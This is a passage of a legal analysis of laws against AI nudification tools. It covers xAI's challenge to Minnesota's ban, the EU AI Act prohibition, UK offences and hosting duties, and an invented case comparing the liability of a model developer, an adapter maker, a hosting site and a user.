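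Some of these examples are convincing. Masnick notes that Minnesota's definition of "intimate parts" includes the inner thigh. The legal expert Kathryn Tewson, no admirer of Musk, described a woman who uploads a photo of herself in a sundress and asks Grok to put her in a bikini. Producing that image would seem to break the law. Masnick adds that the state had a model to follow in an earlier law against sharing intimate images without consent, which Minnesota's highest court had upheld partly because it was so carefully limited.

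Minnesota replies, in the Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), that the law regulates a tool, not expression, and that people remain free to make the same picture another way. The state argues that a satirist can use Photoshop to show a politician as a shirtless strongman, and an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. The second example is weak. A patient who wants to see how a mastectomy scar might look can't photograph something that hasn't happened yet, and many people would rather make a fake than pose for a real nude.

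The state is more persuasive on why it needs to act before an image exists. Laws against sharing help only after somebody finds the picture, and criminal laws require an offender whom the state can identify and reach. The state also argues that takedowns remove images without stopping people from making more. Lawmakers heard from three women whose trusted friend had turned ordinary photos, including one from a private Facebook account, into pornography of more than 80 women.

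The Minnesota Attorney General's Office also cited xAI's own figures, which showed that in 2026 the company had suspended 50,000 accounts, made more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC and counted 244 arrests. The state took this as proof of how much illegal material Grok produces. The figures also show what a host can do about misuse, while the developer of a local model would have no such figures to report.

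On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, largely because xAI had delayed suing and had failed to show irreparable harm. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that the ruling didn't decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

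On 2 October, four weeks after the victory, a federal appeal court put Minnesota's law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports. It suggests that the judges took the challenge seriously, but they did not rule that the ban is unconstitutional.

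Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the law had changed Grok in the state before the September ruling paused it. The developer of an open-weight model could only have stopped offering new downloads there.

### Are model weights speech?

The case could matter to open-weight developers even though Grok is a hosted service. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites decisions in which courts treated code for 3D-printed guns and programs that break DVD copy protection as functional tools that the state may regulate. If judges see model weights the same way, a state would need less justification to restrict their release.

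Comparing model weights to a DVD-cracking program is fair up to a point, since almost nobody reads billions of numbers for the ideas in them. But researchers do publish weights so that others can study and criticise their work, and a general image model has thousands of functions, most of them expressive, while a DVD-cracking program has one main function. A law against adapters made for sexual images of real people would be easier to defend than a law against general models, because such adapters also have one main function.

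Masnick's practical worry is that a court could strike down a badly drafted law and leave people thinking that nudification apps are legal. Minnesota could reduce that risk by making lack of consent part of the violation and protecting companies that take reasonable precautions. Arkansas already does both, though its protection for companies applies only in suits by the attorney general.

### Federal limits and the right to compute

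*DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge to the ban in August. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The same order asked for a proposed federal law to override many of them, though it told officials to leave child-safety laws alone. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Congress or the courts would have to do that.

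Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an older federal law, generally prevents states from holding a website liable as the publisher of something a user posted. Minnesota's law expressly leaves this protection intact. A model-sharing site could therefore argue that a user's adapter is the user's responsibility. xAI would find that argument harder to make, because its own model produces the picture.

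Some states want to protect computing from regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 lets the state restrict people's private use of computers for lawful purposes only if the restriction is necessary and closely tailored to a compelling interest. One such interest listed in the Act is protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes.

A law like Montana's probably wouldn't stop a state from punishing someone who makes a fake nude, because a ban would make that use unlawful. It would be a more serious obstacle to requiring a filter on every home computer, since the filter would mostly restrict innocent users. But it is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can change it, and it doesn't override federal law.

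### The European Union

The European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to add nudification to the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits. Their agreement covers AI systems intended for making sexual images of identifiable people without consent or for making AI-CSAM, as well as systems placed on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use. This combines the purpose test in English law with the safeguards test in Arkansas law. The agreement gives companies until 2 December 2026 to comply.

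The AI Act exempts many open-source releases from its other duties but not from its prohibitions, so a company can't avoid the ban by giving its software away. However, the Act distinguishes an AI system from a model, and weights become part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as an interface. A developer that publishes only a file of weights might therefore claim that it hasn't supplied a system, though anyone who packages that file with an easy-to-use editor clearly has.

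The Act also largely leaves out private individuals. It regulates products supplied in the course of business, even free ones, but not people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban probably doesn't cover a hobbyist who shares an adapter for free or someone who runs it at home. Those cases fall under each country's criminal law.

### What model-sharing sites have to do

Under section 99, a site that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know that the file was a generator and promptly removes it on finding out. Section 72 has the same rule for AI-CSAM tools. Neither section requires the site to check what it hosts. This protects a small site that can't examine every upload, but it also gives a careless site that waits for complaints an advantage over one that checks each adapter and must act on what it finds.

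The UK now also requires companies to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours and stop people uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Because that duty covers only images, a site might have to delete an adapter's sample pictures but could leave the adapter itself up, unless the site also knew that the adapter was a generator.

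EU law protects a hosting site from liability for illegal material until the site knows about it, and requires the site to give people a way to report such material. It is hard for a model-sharing site to decide whether an adapter is illegal when the adapter's page shows only clothed portraits.

California has gone further in two laws passed in 2025. One lets victims sue people who knowingly or recklessly help others make or share sexual deepfakes. It presumes wrongdoing if a supplier keeps a deepfake pornography service running for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the service does. This could affect the companies that run variants on their servers for other businesses. The other law applies directly to sites that offer model weights for download, but the duty it imposes from 2027 is about labelling.

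### One adapter and four people

An invented case shows how differently these laws assign responsibility. A company releases a general image model after filtering its training data to remove nudity. Dan, a hobbyist, trains an adapter on photos of Ruth, a teacher, and uploads it to a model-sharing site with two sexual sample pictures. Sam downloads the adapter, makes fake nudes of Ruth at home and shows them to nobody. Ruth consented to none of this. The table is based on the assumption that everyone is in the place named and that the courts let Minnesota enforce its law.

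| | England and Wales | Arkansas | Minnesota | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Probably not liable | Ruth can sue; the state can too if safeguards were unreasonable | Depends on how much skill the model needs | Depends on its safeguards and whether it supplied a system |
| Dan | Up to 3 years for the adapter | Guilty of making and sharing the samples; Ruth can sue | Possibly liable for offering the adapter | Probably not covered |
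| Site | Not liable until it knows | Federal law probably protects it | Federal law probably protects it | Separate hosting rules apply |
| Sam | Up to 6 months for making the fakes | Guilty of making the fakes | Not covered | Not covered |

Dan is the easiest person to convict under English law, because the sample pictures show what the adapter is for and posting them is a separate offence. If he had uploaded only clothed portraits and called the file "Ruth, realistic", prosecutors would need other evidence of the adapter's purpose, such as a forum post recommending it for nudes.

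Sam commits no offence in England by downloading the adapter. But if Sam permanently merges it into the general model, as many programs allow, Sam may have "made or adapted" a generator, an offence that carries up to three years in prison. Sam could then face a much heavier sentence because of a routine technical choice, even though the pictures would be the same. If Ruth were a child and Dan had made the adapter to generate abuse images, just keeping it would be a crime once section 72 is in force.

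Ruth may care less about punishment than about getting the adapter removed. Her best chance is to report it to the site, because the site loses its legal protection in England once it knows about the adapter. Reporting it won't retrieve Sam's copy. In Arkansas she could sue the company, which is more likely than Dan to have money but may also be the least to blame of the four.

### When the developer is abroad

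Section 99 extends to British nationals and British companies when they act abroad, but not to foreign companies such as the Chinese developers of Wan and MiniMax H3. Prosecutors could argue that offering a download to people in England amounts to supplying it there, but even if a court agreed, they would still have to bring someone to trial. These obstacles matter a great deal when the target is a foreign nudification business that operates openly, but hardly at all when it is the developer of a general model, which probably hasn't committed the offence anyway.

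Minnesota's law gives its courts jurisdiction if either side lives in the state, so Ruth could sue there if she were a resident. But the US Constitution limits a state's power over a defendant with no real connection to it, and collecting damages from a company with no American assets would be hard. The AI Act covers foreign companies that supply the EU market, and the threat of losing that market gives regulators some power over large ones. MiniMax left the EU out of its open-weight licence for H3, which may help the company argue that it never supplied the model there, even if people there run copies.

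Dan and Sam can't escape English law by using a foreign model. If the site hosting the adapter is American, the British authorities may struggle to prosecute it, but they can still report the adapter and ask the site to remove it.
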